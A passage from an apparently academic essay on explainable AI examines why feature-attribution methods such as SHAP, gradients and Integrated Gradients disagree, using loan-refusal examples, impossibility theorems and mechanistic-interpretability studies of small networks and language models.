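(The last row assumes that people who earn £30,000 have also missed 0.5 payments on average.) Income lowers the applicant's risk in one row, raises it in another and has no effect in a third. All the rows are correct. Her £30,000 makes her a better risk than someone with no income and a worse one than the average applicant.

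This explains why, in Krishna and colleagues' results, Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Gradient and SmoothGrad both measure rates of change. Gradient×Input is a one-step approximation to Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, so those two should usually be close.

SHAP explanations can also differ when inputs are correlated, because some versions of SHAP fill in an unknown entry without regard to the known ones, while others use the known entries to predict it. Suppose the lender's form also has a postcode, which the model ignores, and people in this applicant's postcode earn less than average. A version that predicts missing entries gives the postcode a positive score, because knowing it makes a low income more likely, while a version that doesn't gives it zero. Based on the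 positive score, the statement "Your postcode raised your estimated risk" would misreport what the model used, even though the score was calculated correctly. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to this choice and to how methods treat interactions between features, and searches for regions of the data where explanations agree.

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for checking a disagreement:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output (a probability, say, and not a score from an earlier stage) and divide the input into the same features.
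2. Compare their baselines and their ways of treating a feature as absent.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps haven't accounted for it.

They also state the broader principle that a disagreement between methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of altering inputs and a definition of absence. Most of Krishna and colleagues' pairs would fail the second step. In Hwang and colleagues' example, two SHAP runs gave Alice, a refused applicant, different reasons. Those runs would reach the third step, since they differed only in their random samples.

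I think the reply succeeds against anyone who infers from disagreement alone that at least one method must be wrong. But the principle is too strong. In the linear model above, the gradient is the same for every applicant. If another model's gradient at one applicant differs from the average gradient along the path from the baseline, the model's sensitivity to some input must change along that path. Disagreement between two methods with different definitions can therefore reveal a fact about the model.

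The reply that the methods measure different things also does little to help the applicant. Bordt and colleagues anticipated it in a footnote, where they say this is exactly their point. A letter that gives "the main reason" for a refusal doesn't mention the baseline, which the lender chose.

Measures of faithfulness can't make the choice for us. One of them, infidelity, tests how well the scores $\phi$ predict the change in the output $s$ when the input $x$ changes by a random amount $I$:

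$$\mathbb{E}_I\big[(\phi^\top I-(s(x)-s(x-I)))^2\big].$$

The gradient scores in the table have a perfect infidelity of zero, and the SHAP scores do badly. The ranking reverses if we test whether the scores add up to the gap between this applicant and the average one, because only the SHAP scores do (0.10 + 0.075 = 0.175). Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity can also reverse the rankings given by sufficiency and by comprehensiveness.

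### Rival models

Other studies compare explanations of different models, so they can't show that one model's decision has several explanations. In Bordt and colleagues' simulations on diabetes records, a linear regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they agreed about a patient. On the German loans, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a tree-based model also worked for a logistic regression. An applicant who follows a lender's advice could therefore be refused again if the lender has since replaced its model with an equally accurate one.

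Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, repeated the comparison of models on a much larger scale. The study trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, kept only the cases where all five models agreed, and compared their SHAP scores in pairs. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based and a linear model. For 200 people in a census dataset, one tree-based model, XGBoost, consistently relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, and the logistic regression on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore be alarmed only by the logistic regression's explanation.

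The 35.4% figure is good evidence that matching predictions don't guarantee matching explanations. I am less sure about the gap between model families. Thackshanaramana used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for the logistic regression, so some of the gap may come from the explainers. Sarpong and Commey's second step is meant to catch this problem. When the study used LIME for both families, on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08, which Thackshanaramana attributes to LIME's linear approximations. A controlled experiment found a correlation of exactly 1 between XGBoost models trained with different random seeds, probably because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling and so the seed changed nothing.

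*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) suggests that model families diverge most when no single feature dominates, because each family can then use a different subset of features. The link was statistically significant on two of its datasets but not on two others.

### Language models

Such comparisons are harder to run on language models. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees behind Shapley values assume the same input always gives the same output, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. It is also unclear whether to score word fragments, phrases or whole documents. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem.

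Explanation methods have disagreed on text models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2019 finding by Jain and Wallace that attention weights, which people had read as explanations, often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance. Attention weights are numbers inside a network that control how much it draws on each word.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined how language models explain their own decisions about whether two records describe the same thing. It compared the features that a model scored as most important with the changes that the model proposed to reverse its answer. These overlapped little for ChatGPT-5, even less for Llama-3.1, and more for Claude-4.6. The amount of overlap doesn't prove either explanation true or false, because a feature can matter a great deal without being the easiest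 one to change, and a model could write two consistent accounts that both misdescribe its computation.

### Agreement as evidence

If several methods all rank income first, that is some evidence that income mattered, provided the methods would probably have disagreed if it hadn't. Agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP is weaker evidence than it seems, because both run the model on altered copies of an application, many of which describe people unlike any real applicant. If the model behaves oddly on those copies, both methods can be wrong in the same way.

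Agreement between repeated runs can be misleading too. On a credit dataset of 45,000 people, Hwang and colleagues found that the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of SHAP runs on the same neural network. One remedy is to replace the random sample of other people's records that SHAP uses with a fixed summary that groups similar records. The runs then agreed much better, but in 78% to 90% of comparisons, their top three features differed substantially from those obtained with the full data.

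Explanations can also be compared across equally accurate models. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that the more such models agreed in their explanations, the better those explanations tended to match the process that generated the data. This helps a scientist studying the data, but an applicant refused a loan wants to know about the lender's model, which may have learned something else. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), on detecting poultry disease from sound recordings, warns that models may agree because they all rely on a constant background noise. An explanation that cites the noise would then be faithful to the models, even though it would be a bad account of the disease.

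An explanation can agree with experts without being faithful to how the model made its decision. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) studied a training method that made brain-scan classifiers' explanations overlap more with the tumours marked on the scans. Of three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one didn't change.

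Training can make explanation methods agree more about a model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks with a penalty for disagreement between Gradient and Integrated Gradients, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the penalty, it rose from 56% to 79%. The networks lost some accuracy but were still more accurate than linear models.

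The researchers added random features with no predictive value to check whether the methods were now agreeing on meaningless explanations. On electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these among the five most important features in 9.1% of cases with the penalty and 11.8% without it, so the explanations had not become uninformative. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus does not in itself make a model more interpretable. It does make the choice of method matter less, which would limit a lender's freedom to pick a convenient explanation. But the penalty changes the model, and the retrained networks were closer to linear. Someone refused by the old model can't use the new model's explanations to decide which of the old, conflicting ones to believe.

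## Theorems on the limits of feature attribution

When two explanation methods disagree, a theorem can rule out the possibility that a better method would settle the question, because it covers every method with certain properties, including methods nobody has invented yet. But a theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, and people often quote its conclusion without stating them. The oldest theorem in this area seems to support a single true explanation, since it proves that only one way of dividing the credit is acceptable.

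### Shapley's theorem and the choice it leaves open

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a team should divide what it earns. He described the team as a set $N$ of $n$ players with a value function $v$, where $v(S)$ is the amount that the group $S$ could earn without the others. The Shapley value gives player $j$

$$\phi_j(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big].$$

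The bracket is the amount that $j$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders of arrival in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. This is the only formula that satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
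- Additivity: if we merge two games by adding their value functions, each player's share is the sum of her shares in the two games.

In SHAP, the players are the entries on the form. The uniqueness theorem takes $v$ as given, but a lender's model doesn't come with a $v$, because it gives an output only for a completed form. Someone has to decide what to count as the output when, for example, only the income is filled in. The theorem holds for every such decision, so it doesn't show that SHAP's scores are the right ones, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to think they are.

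The two common choices correspond to two versions of SHAP. If $X$ is a random applicant and $x_S$ are the known entries, the interventional version ignores $x_S$ when it fills in the remaining entries, which gives $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})]$. The conditional version uses $x_S$ to fill them in, which gives $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$.

Suppose a lender's form has two entries. The postcode entry $x_1$ is 1 if the applicant's postcode is on a list, and the race entry $x_2$ is 1 if she belongs to a particular racial group. The model outputs $x_1$, and the lender refuses anyone who gets a 1. The town is completely segregated, so $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and each is 1 for half the applicants. One applicant has $x_1=x_2=1$.

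| Known entries | $v$, interventional | $v$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Race | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when we know her race but not her postcode. The interventional version then draws a postcode from the whole town, half of which is on the list. The conditional version averages over people of her race, who all live at listed postcodes.

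With two entries there are two orders, each with weight ½. The interventional scores are

$$\phi_{\text{postcode}}=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5,\qquad \phi_{\text{race}}=\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0,$$

and the conditional scores are

$$\phi_{\text{postcode}}=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25,\qquad \phi_{\text{race}}=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25.$$

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the gap between her output and the average, and both satisfy all four axioms. Race is a dummy player in the interventional game but not in the conditional one.

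The interventional score measures whether the model uses the applicant's race entry. It is zero because changing that entry alone would never change the output. This matters if she complains that the lender treated her differently because of the race on her form. The conditional score measures whether her race carries information about the output. It does, which matters if she complains that the postcode list is a proxy for race. A lender that reported only the interventional score could truthfully say that its model made no use of race, but this would hide the fact that the lender refuses everyone of her race and nobody else.

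Neither score is a complete test for discrimination. Conditional scores can't show which entry the model uses. If the model output $x_2$ instead of $x_1$, they would still be 0.25 each, because the two models give the same output for every person in town. They also depend on what else is on the form. If we add a school that always matches race, the three entries get about 0.17 each, although race is as informative as before. Interventional scores rely on the model's output for invented people, here someone of the applicant's race at an unlisted postcode. Comparing refusal rates, which are 100% and 0%, is a simpler way to measure the disparity itself.

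We can keep Shapley's uniqueness if we give up the assumption that the model determines the value function $v$. We then choose a question and the value function that matches it, and exactly one set of scores answers that question.

### One score, opposite behaviour

Even if everyone agrees on $v$, the applicant may not be able to learn what she wants to know from the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied what people can infer from attribution scores about how a model would respond to a change in one input. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over a reference population, which is Shapley's efficiency axiom. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions,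 one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

In the theorem, a user sees the scores for one case and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model, for example that a slightly higher income would lower this applicant's estimated risk or that it would raise it. The user may follow any rule, including one that involves tossing a coin. The rule's specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, taken for whichever model satisfying that hypothesis makes this probability lowest. Its sensitivity is the corresponding worst-case probability of correctly choosing the second. For every complete and linear method and every rule,

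$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. So no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

The theorem requires that the input can vary across an interval around the applicant's value, and that the reference population includes some people outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also include models that behave in either of the hypothesised ways near the applicant and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this last condition.

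An invented example with one input shows the idea of the proof. Two models estimate risk from income, and each model's estimates follow straight lines between the values in the table.

| Income | Risk, model A | Risk, model B |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| £25,000 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| £30,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| £35,000 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| £50,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose half of the reference population earns £10,000 and the other half £50,000, so each model's average output is 0.30. For an applicant who earns £30,000, completeness means the score for income must be 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10 in both models. Yet a £5,000 rise would lower her risk under model A and increase it under model B. She can't tell from the +0.10 alone which model she faces.

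The general proof works the same way. We choose any behaviour near the applicant and any score, then change the model far away from her until its average output produces that score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because we can build the models so that only one input matters. This construction can give the same score to two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant, and different scores to two models that agree exactly near her.

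Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. One is recourse, where the user wants to know whether to increase or decrease an input to get a better result. The other is detecting spurious features, for example checking whether a model that diagnoses disease from X-rays responds to a watermark on the image. They also cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, but a score near zero doesn't support that conclusion. The plain gradient does detect whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in an input, because it doesn't depend on a distant reference population.

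Because a worst-case guarantee may not matter much if the worst models never occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and showed that for suitable reference populations the score gives the wrong sign for the slope more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how each network actually responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it treated every pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually look at a highlighted region.

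A more direct approach works better. To find out whether a higher income would help, one can raise the income and run the model again. For spurious features, Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries $n$ random values of the input and reports a dependence if the output responds. Suppose the output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, and we want to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. The test never raises a false alarm, and in the worst case it misses a real effect with probability

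$$\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n,$$

which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. The cost rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. With ten inputs, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in output from 5% changes in the inputs with over 90% sensitivity. A bank can easily afford that, but an applicant who has only a letter can't run the model even once.

A defender of SHAP could reject the assumption of a rich model class. In a linear model, dividing an input's score by the input's difference from its average gives its weight. A lender could also require that estimated risk never rise with income, which rules out model B, but that requirement already gives the direction without any scores. The defender could also object that the user in the theorem sees scores for only one case. At an income of £35,000, the score is +0.05 under model A and +0.15 under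 model B, so a second score reveals the direction. But computing that score requires running the model on the second income, which already reveals the direction.

The simplest defence is to stop using the scores to infer what an applicant should change. The +0.10 is correct for both models, because in each the applicant's income puts her that far above the average risk. The theorem undermines the step from "your income raised your estimated risk" to "you should earn more", which many people would take without noticing.

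### Rankings across equally good models

A lender that retrains its model faces another problem, because the new model may be just as accurate and rank the reasons differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of inputs by their overall importance in a model, measured for example by the average size of their SHAP scores. They define three properties:

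- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever that input is more important in the model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one input above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.)

According to one theorem, no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are collinear (strongly correlated) and equally good models disagree about which of two such inputs matters more. For example, income may matter more in one model, and the ratio of debt to income may matter more in another. A complete ranking has to put one of these inputs above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it gives the same order for both models, so it isn't faithful to one of them.

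Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. While translating their work into Lean, they found two inconsistencies in an earlier version of their axioms. The central theorem needs no assumption beyond the disagreement between models. Their numerical predictions about particular kinds of model need further axioms, and they describe those predictions as correct only to an order of magnitude.

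The proof is short because the result is nearly obvious, since one fixed order can't match two opposite orders. It is harder to explain why equally good models should disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry. If swapping two inputs leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles in any model gives another model with exactly the same expected error. The new model reverses any difference in importance between the two inputs.

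Real inputs are rarely so symmetrical, so Caraker and colleagues tested how often the problem occurs in practice. They trained 20 tree-based models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair of inputs changed order of importance in more than 10% of the models. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time. Instability requires similar importance as well as correlation. The researchers found no unstable pairs among the correlated inputs in 32,581 Lending Club loans. Age and length of credit history are correlated there, but age was about three times as important, so every model ranked it higher.

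For feature rankings to change, training must also vary in some way. XGBoost produces the same model for every seed if it always uses all the rows and columns of the data. When Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed but trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, some pairs of features swapped places about half the time. A lender whose rankings never change may only be retraining on the same records.

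This theorem compares rankings across models. Each model has its own faithful and complete ranking unless two inputs are exactly tied, so the result doesn't show that a particular refusal has several true explanations. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications in which five kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, were correlated. Among 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% would have had a different top reason for refusal under another of the 25 trained models. That is a good reason to worry about how arbitrary the reasons are, but only the top reason under the lender's own model explains its decision.

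The same caution applies to their claim that a fairness audit of a single model can be a "coin flip". Two auditors who examine separately trained models may reach opposite conclusions about a proxy, and each may be right about the model they examined.

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness to escape the contradiction. Their method, DASH, trains many models, averages the importance of each input across them, and reports a tie when the difference between two inputs isn't statistically significant. On synthetic data, averaging over 25 models reduced how often correlated inputs swapped places in the ranking from 16–19% to 3–4%. Another approach, which ranks two inputs only when their confidence intervals don't overlap, gave even more stable rankings but ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

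Averaging can be expensive when two inputs are nearly equal. If $\Delta$ is the true gap in their average importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gap from model to model, keeping reversals below 5% takes about

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. For the two cell measurements, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, which gives about 120 models. In the experiment, averages of 25 models still disagreed 29.8% of the time. The rate fell to zero for averages of 50, but only 50 models were available, and there is just one way to average all of them, so the zero is probably an artefact.

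Averaging creates a more serious problem for a refused applicant, because the average no longer describes the model used to refuse her. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender whose models differ in how much they rely on income and the debt ratio could write that the two are "jointly the primary risk factors". That explanation would be stable, but it would be false about her refusal if the lender's own model relied almost entirely on the debt ratio. Caraker and colleagues recommend showing a single model's scores, with a warning about instability, to people who need to debug that model. An applicant who wants to challenge a decision also needs the scores of the model that was used.

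She would do better to give up stability, because an explanation of one refusal only has to be faithful to the model that made it. Stability is a reasonable requirement for a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict cancer, whichever model is in use. The theorem also doesn't apply if the lender builds a preference into training, such as always using income before the debt ratio. The ranking is then reproducible because the lender chose it in advance.

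### Simplified explanations when the applicants change

Anyone who keeps a single model and a simplified explanation of it still has to accept that the explanation will be wrong in some cases. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that a change in the data can expose these errors. The theorem compares the true pattern in the data with a simpler model built from an explanation. On the original data, their average errors differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$. But there is a group of cases, $A$, in which the simple model's average error is higher by at least $\delta$. Now replace a share $\lambda$ of the data with cases from $A$. On the new data, the simple model's error exceeds that of the true pattern by at least

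$$\lambda\delta-\varepsilon_0.$$

The theorem also applies to explanations of a lender's decisions if the lender's model replaces the true pattern and an error means that the explanation gives a different decision from the model. Suppose a surrogate model gives the same decision as the real model for 98% of applicants. All of its errors are on applicants from one district, who make up 4% of the total, and it gets half of them wrong. Then $\varepsilon_0=0.02$ and $\delta=0.5$. The lender opens a branch in that district, and a fifth of all applications now come through the branch, while the rest have the same mix as before. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 8%. The actual rate is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 11.6%, so fidelity falls from 98% to 88.4%.

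Half of the applicants from that district were already getting a false account of how the model worked, and the 98% average hid this. The new branch didn't make the surrogate worse for anyone.

Li calls the shift needed to expose such errors modest, which is true only if the errors are modest too. Replacing 1% of the data can raise the error rate by at most one percentage point. So a small change in the applicants can't make a good explanation terrible on average, although it can expose a hidden flaw.

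A defender could drop the assumption that the explanation simplifies the model. If the lender's model is a short list of rules, the list is an exact explanation and no group $A$ exists. Rudin's case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions relies on this possibility. The defender could also narrow the claim to one applicant or to a stated set of applicants. A statement to one applicant, such as "with an income of £45,000 you would have received the loan", doesn't become false when different people start to apply.

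Li concludes instead that we should look for a set of explanations rather than one. To belong to the set, an explanation must be close to the true relationships in the data, and a model that uses it must predict almost as well as the best available model. Li uses "faithful" to mean true to the data, so a faithful explanation in this sense could still misdescribe the basis of a particular model's decision.

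The proposed system, RashomonLLM, uses a language model to write an explanation as a list of rules, make predictions by following those rules, and then revise the explanation based on the mistakes. Li repeats this process from about 50 differently worded prompts, hiding a random fifth of the inputs in each round. A final step splits the resulting explanations into separate claims and keeps those that appear in more than half of the explanations.

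To test the system against a known answer, Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula with four independent inputs. The system's ranking of the inputs correlated with the true ranking at 0.97 on average, compared with 0.71 for SHAP applied to standard models. Li also meant the example to show that equally accurate models yield different explanations, but the differences are small. All five standard models ranked credit inquiries first and length of credit history second, and disagreed only about the other two inputs, whose true importance was nearly equal (24 and 25).

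On real data the system predicted slightly better than its rivals. In 92.1% of cases it correctly predicted whether a bank customer would leave, against 90.2% for the winner of a public competition on the same data. Its typical error in predicting survival after a transplant was 19.8 months, against 20.4 for the competition winner. On a live-streaming platform it predicted clicks with 77.1% accuracy, against 76.1% for the best specialised model. When Li replaced the explanations on that platform with irrelevant text of the same length, accuracy fell to 71.1%, so the content of the explanations helped.

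These results support the claim that good explanations can improve predictions, but they are weaker evidence that a set of explanations is needed. On the streaming data, accuracy was 75.5% with one explanation and only 1.6 percentage points higher with 50. Removing the highest-ranked input lowered accuracy by 25.1 points with one explanation and by 27.3 with 50, a difference of only 2.2 points.

The combined explanation is also a single simplified explanation, so the theorem should apply to it. Li replies that explanations produced independently will be wrong in different places, so a consensus has fewer errors and it takes a larger shift in the data to expose them. In one check, training on earlier records and testing on later ones reduced accuracy only from 77.1% to 76.7%. But the reply depends on the errors being different, and all the explanations come from the same language model and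 the same data, so they may share errors that the consensus would repeat.

A majority vote could also remove what an applicant most needs to know. If a third of the explanations mention that a postcode counts against people with missed payments, and the rest describe the same refusals in terms of income, the summary would leave the postcode out. If the lender published the whole set, the applicant could see that some explanations mention the postcode and ask for a test of the lender's actual model with a different one.

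## Searches inside networks for the mechanism behind a decision

Running a lender's model with a different postcode shows what it outputs, but not how it gets there. Two models can give the same output for every application and still work differently, like the two programs described earlier, one of which checked income first and the other the postcode. An applicant who wants to know which check produced her refusal needs someone to look inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this for neural networks, and they hope internal evidence can settle questions that behaviour leaves open. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares this to when psychologists added brain imaging to experiments that had only measured behaviour.

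It is also easy to invent an explanation of how a network works internally. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops a theory of when a simple algorithm describes a network, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with the model's internal workings. Researchers therefore need tests that an invented explanation would fail, and ideally tests that only one explanation can pass.

### Two ways to search

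Suppose a lender's network flags an application for a manual check when the form and the payroll records disagree about whether the applicant has a job. Let $A$ be 1 if the form lists a job, and $B$ be 1 if the records do. The network should output 1 when exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is 1, a function known as XOR. Several algorithms can compute it. One checks whether at least one source lists a job and whether both do, then flags the application if only the first is true. Another checks whether a job appears only on the form and whether one appears only in the records, then flags the application if either is true.

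Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, distinguish two strategies for finding out which algorithm a network uses. One is to look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Researchers delete some of the units and connections, run what is left as a network in its own right, and compare its outputs with those of the full network. If $S$ is the circuit, $g$ the full network and $\mathbf{x}$ the set of test inputs, the circuit error is

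$$1-\frac{1}{|\mathbf{x}|}\sum_{x\in\mathbf{x}}\mathbb{1}[S(x)=g(x)],$$

which is the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Once they have a circuit with little or no error, they work out what each of its units computes.

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm first, then look for the units that hold its intermediate results. Researchers test the proposal with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one application, the source, and record the activations (output values) of the units that supposedly hold one of these results. They then run the network on a second application, the base, but replace those units' activations with the recorded ones. Finally, they make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether its output matches the network's.

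For example, suppose both sources list a job in the base application, but only the form does in the source application. The first algorithm's result for "both list a job" is yes in the base and no in the source. If we put the "no" into the base run, the algorithm flags an application it would otherwise have let through. If certain units of the network hold this result, replacing their activations in the base run with those from the source run should make the network flag the application too. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. Two yes-or-no inputs allow four applications, so there are 16 pairs to check.

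### Networks small enough to search completely

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough that they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits with zero error. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way of reading its units as logic gates, such as "A or B", and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also tested two candidate algorithms by searching for mappings, which specify which activations stand for which intermediate result. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, a count that excludes any mapping already contained in a larger one. Both algorithms had mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, so the score gave no basis for choosing between them.

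So many readings are possible partly because an activation is a number, and someone has to choose a cutoff between "no" and "yes". Suppose a unit outputs 0 if neither source lists a job, 0.6 if one does and 1.2 if both do. The unit computes "at least one" with a cutoff of 0.3 and "both" with a cutoff of 0.9. Either reading is allowed if the later units have a reading that fits it.

The totals probably exaggerate how many different explanations there are. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found that four fitted perfectly, with 12 mappings in total. Two of these formulas are equivalent to "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)". They use the same units and differ only in whether a unit's value means yes or no, so they seem to be the same explanation in different words. But "at least one" can also be mapped to either of two units, so some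 of the explanations do differ about where the computation happens.

All these explanations agree about which applications the network flags. If the lender tells an applicant that it checked her application because her form and payroll records disagreed, that is true under all of them. The explanations differ about the steps in between, such as whether the network has a unit for missing payroll records. Those differences matter when an intermediate step might amount to inferring a protected attribute from other inputs.

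As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The counts for the first strategy are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

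Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on one to six logic gates at once, expecting that more gates would leave less spare capacity for each. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, with no clear change after that. This is the best evidence in their data that large networks, which learn many tasks, may be less ambiguous. But their size may also make them more ambiguous, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

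They also tried a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It passes 784 pixels through two layers of 128 units, then three layers of three units, to an output. The final part, from the first three-unit layer onwards, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of them extends to a circuit for the whole classifier if we keep all the earlier layers. This is weak evidence about larger networks, though, because the part they searched was as tiny as the toy networks.

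### Two paths to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the small model described earlier to show one reason why the usual tests accept so many explanations. In that model, units $A$ and $B$ both copy the input $X$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Circuits containing only $A$, only $B$ or both all have zero circuit error. Preferring smaller circuits still leaves the two single-unit circuits tied, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable.

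Ablating one unit at a time, here by setting it to 0, can be just as misleading. When $X$ is 1, removing either $A$ or $B$ alone changes nothing because the other still works, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither matters. A program that permanently deletes every unit the network can do without will delete whichever of the two it tries first and keep the other, so the order of the search determines the explanation.

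It helps to force a unit to a value it would not otherwise have and compare the output with what each circuit predicts.

| Test | Model's output | Only $A$ matters | Only $B$ matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X=0$, $A$ forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X=1$, $A$ forced to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $X=0$, $B$ forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $X=1$, $B$ forced to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows alone refute both one-unit circuits. Each row sets $A$ to the value it would have had with the other input, which is an interchange intervention. IIA can therefore distinguish explanations that circuit error can't, although the 159 mappings for XOR show that it can leave more than one.

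Language models have parallel paths too. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", one path goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while a shortcut links Dallas to Austin more directly. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento", so the two-step path does affect the answer. But an explanation that mentioned only that path would omit the shortcut.

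For a refused applicant, redundancy matters most when the two paths carry different information. Suppose $A$ responds to low income, $B$ responds to a listed postcode, and the applicant has both. A lender that deletes units one at a time could delete $B$ first, see that the refusal stands, and publish a circuit containing only $A$. The circuit error on her application would be zero, but the explanation would omit the postcode.

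### Networks that have learned nothing

If a method finds a mechanism in a network with random weights, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases of this kind. Some methods that highlight the important pixels in an image produce equally plausible pictures after researchers randomise the model's weights. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can label, find apparently meaningful features in untrained language models. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks, but their result is less damaging because they chose networks that happened to compute a logic gate.

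Probes are another example. A probe is a simple model trained to read some property from a network's activations, and people often take its success as a sign that the network has learned the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment with BERT, an early language model, in which probes tried to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They did much better than guessing at every layer. The experiment then repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. If $k$ of $B$ random copies score at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

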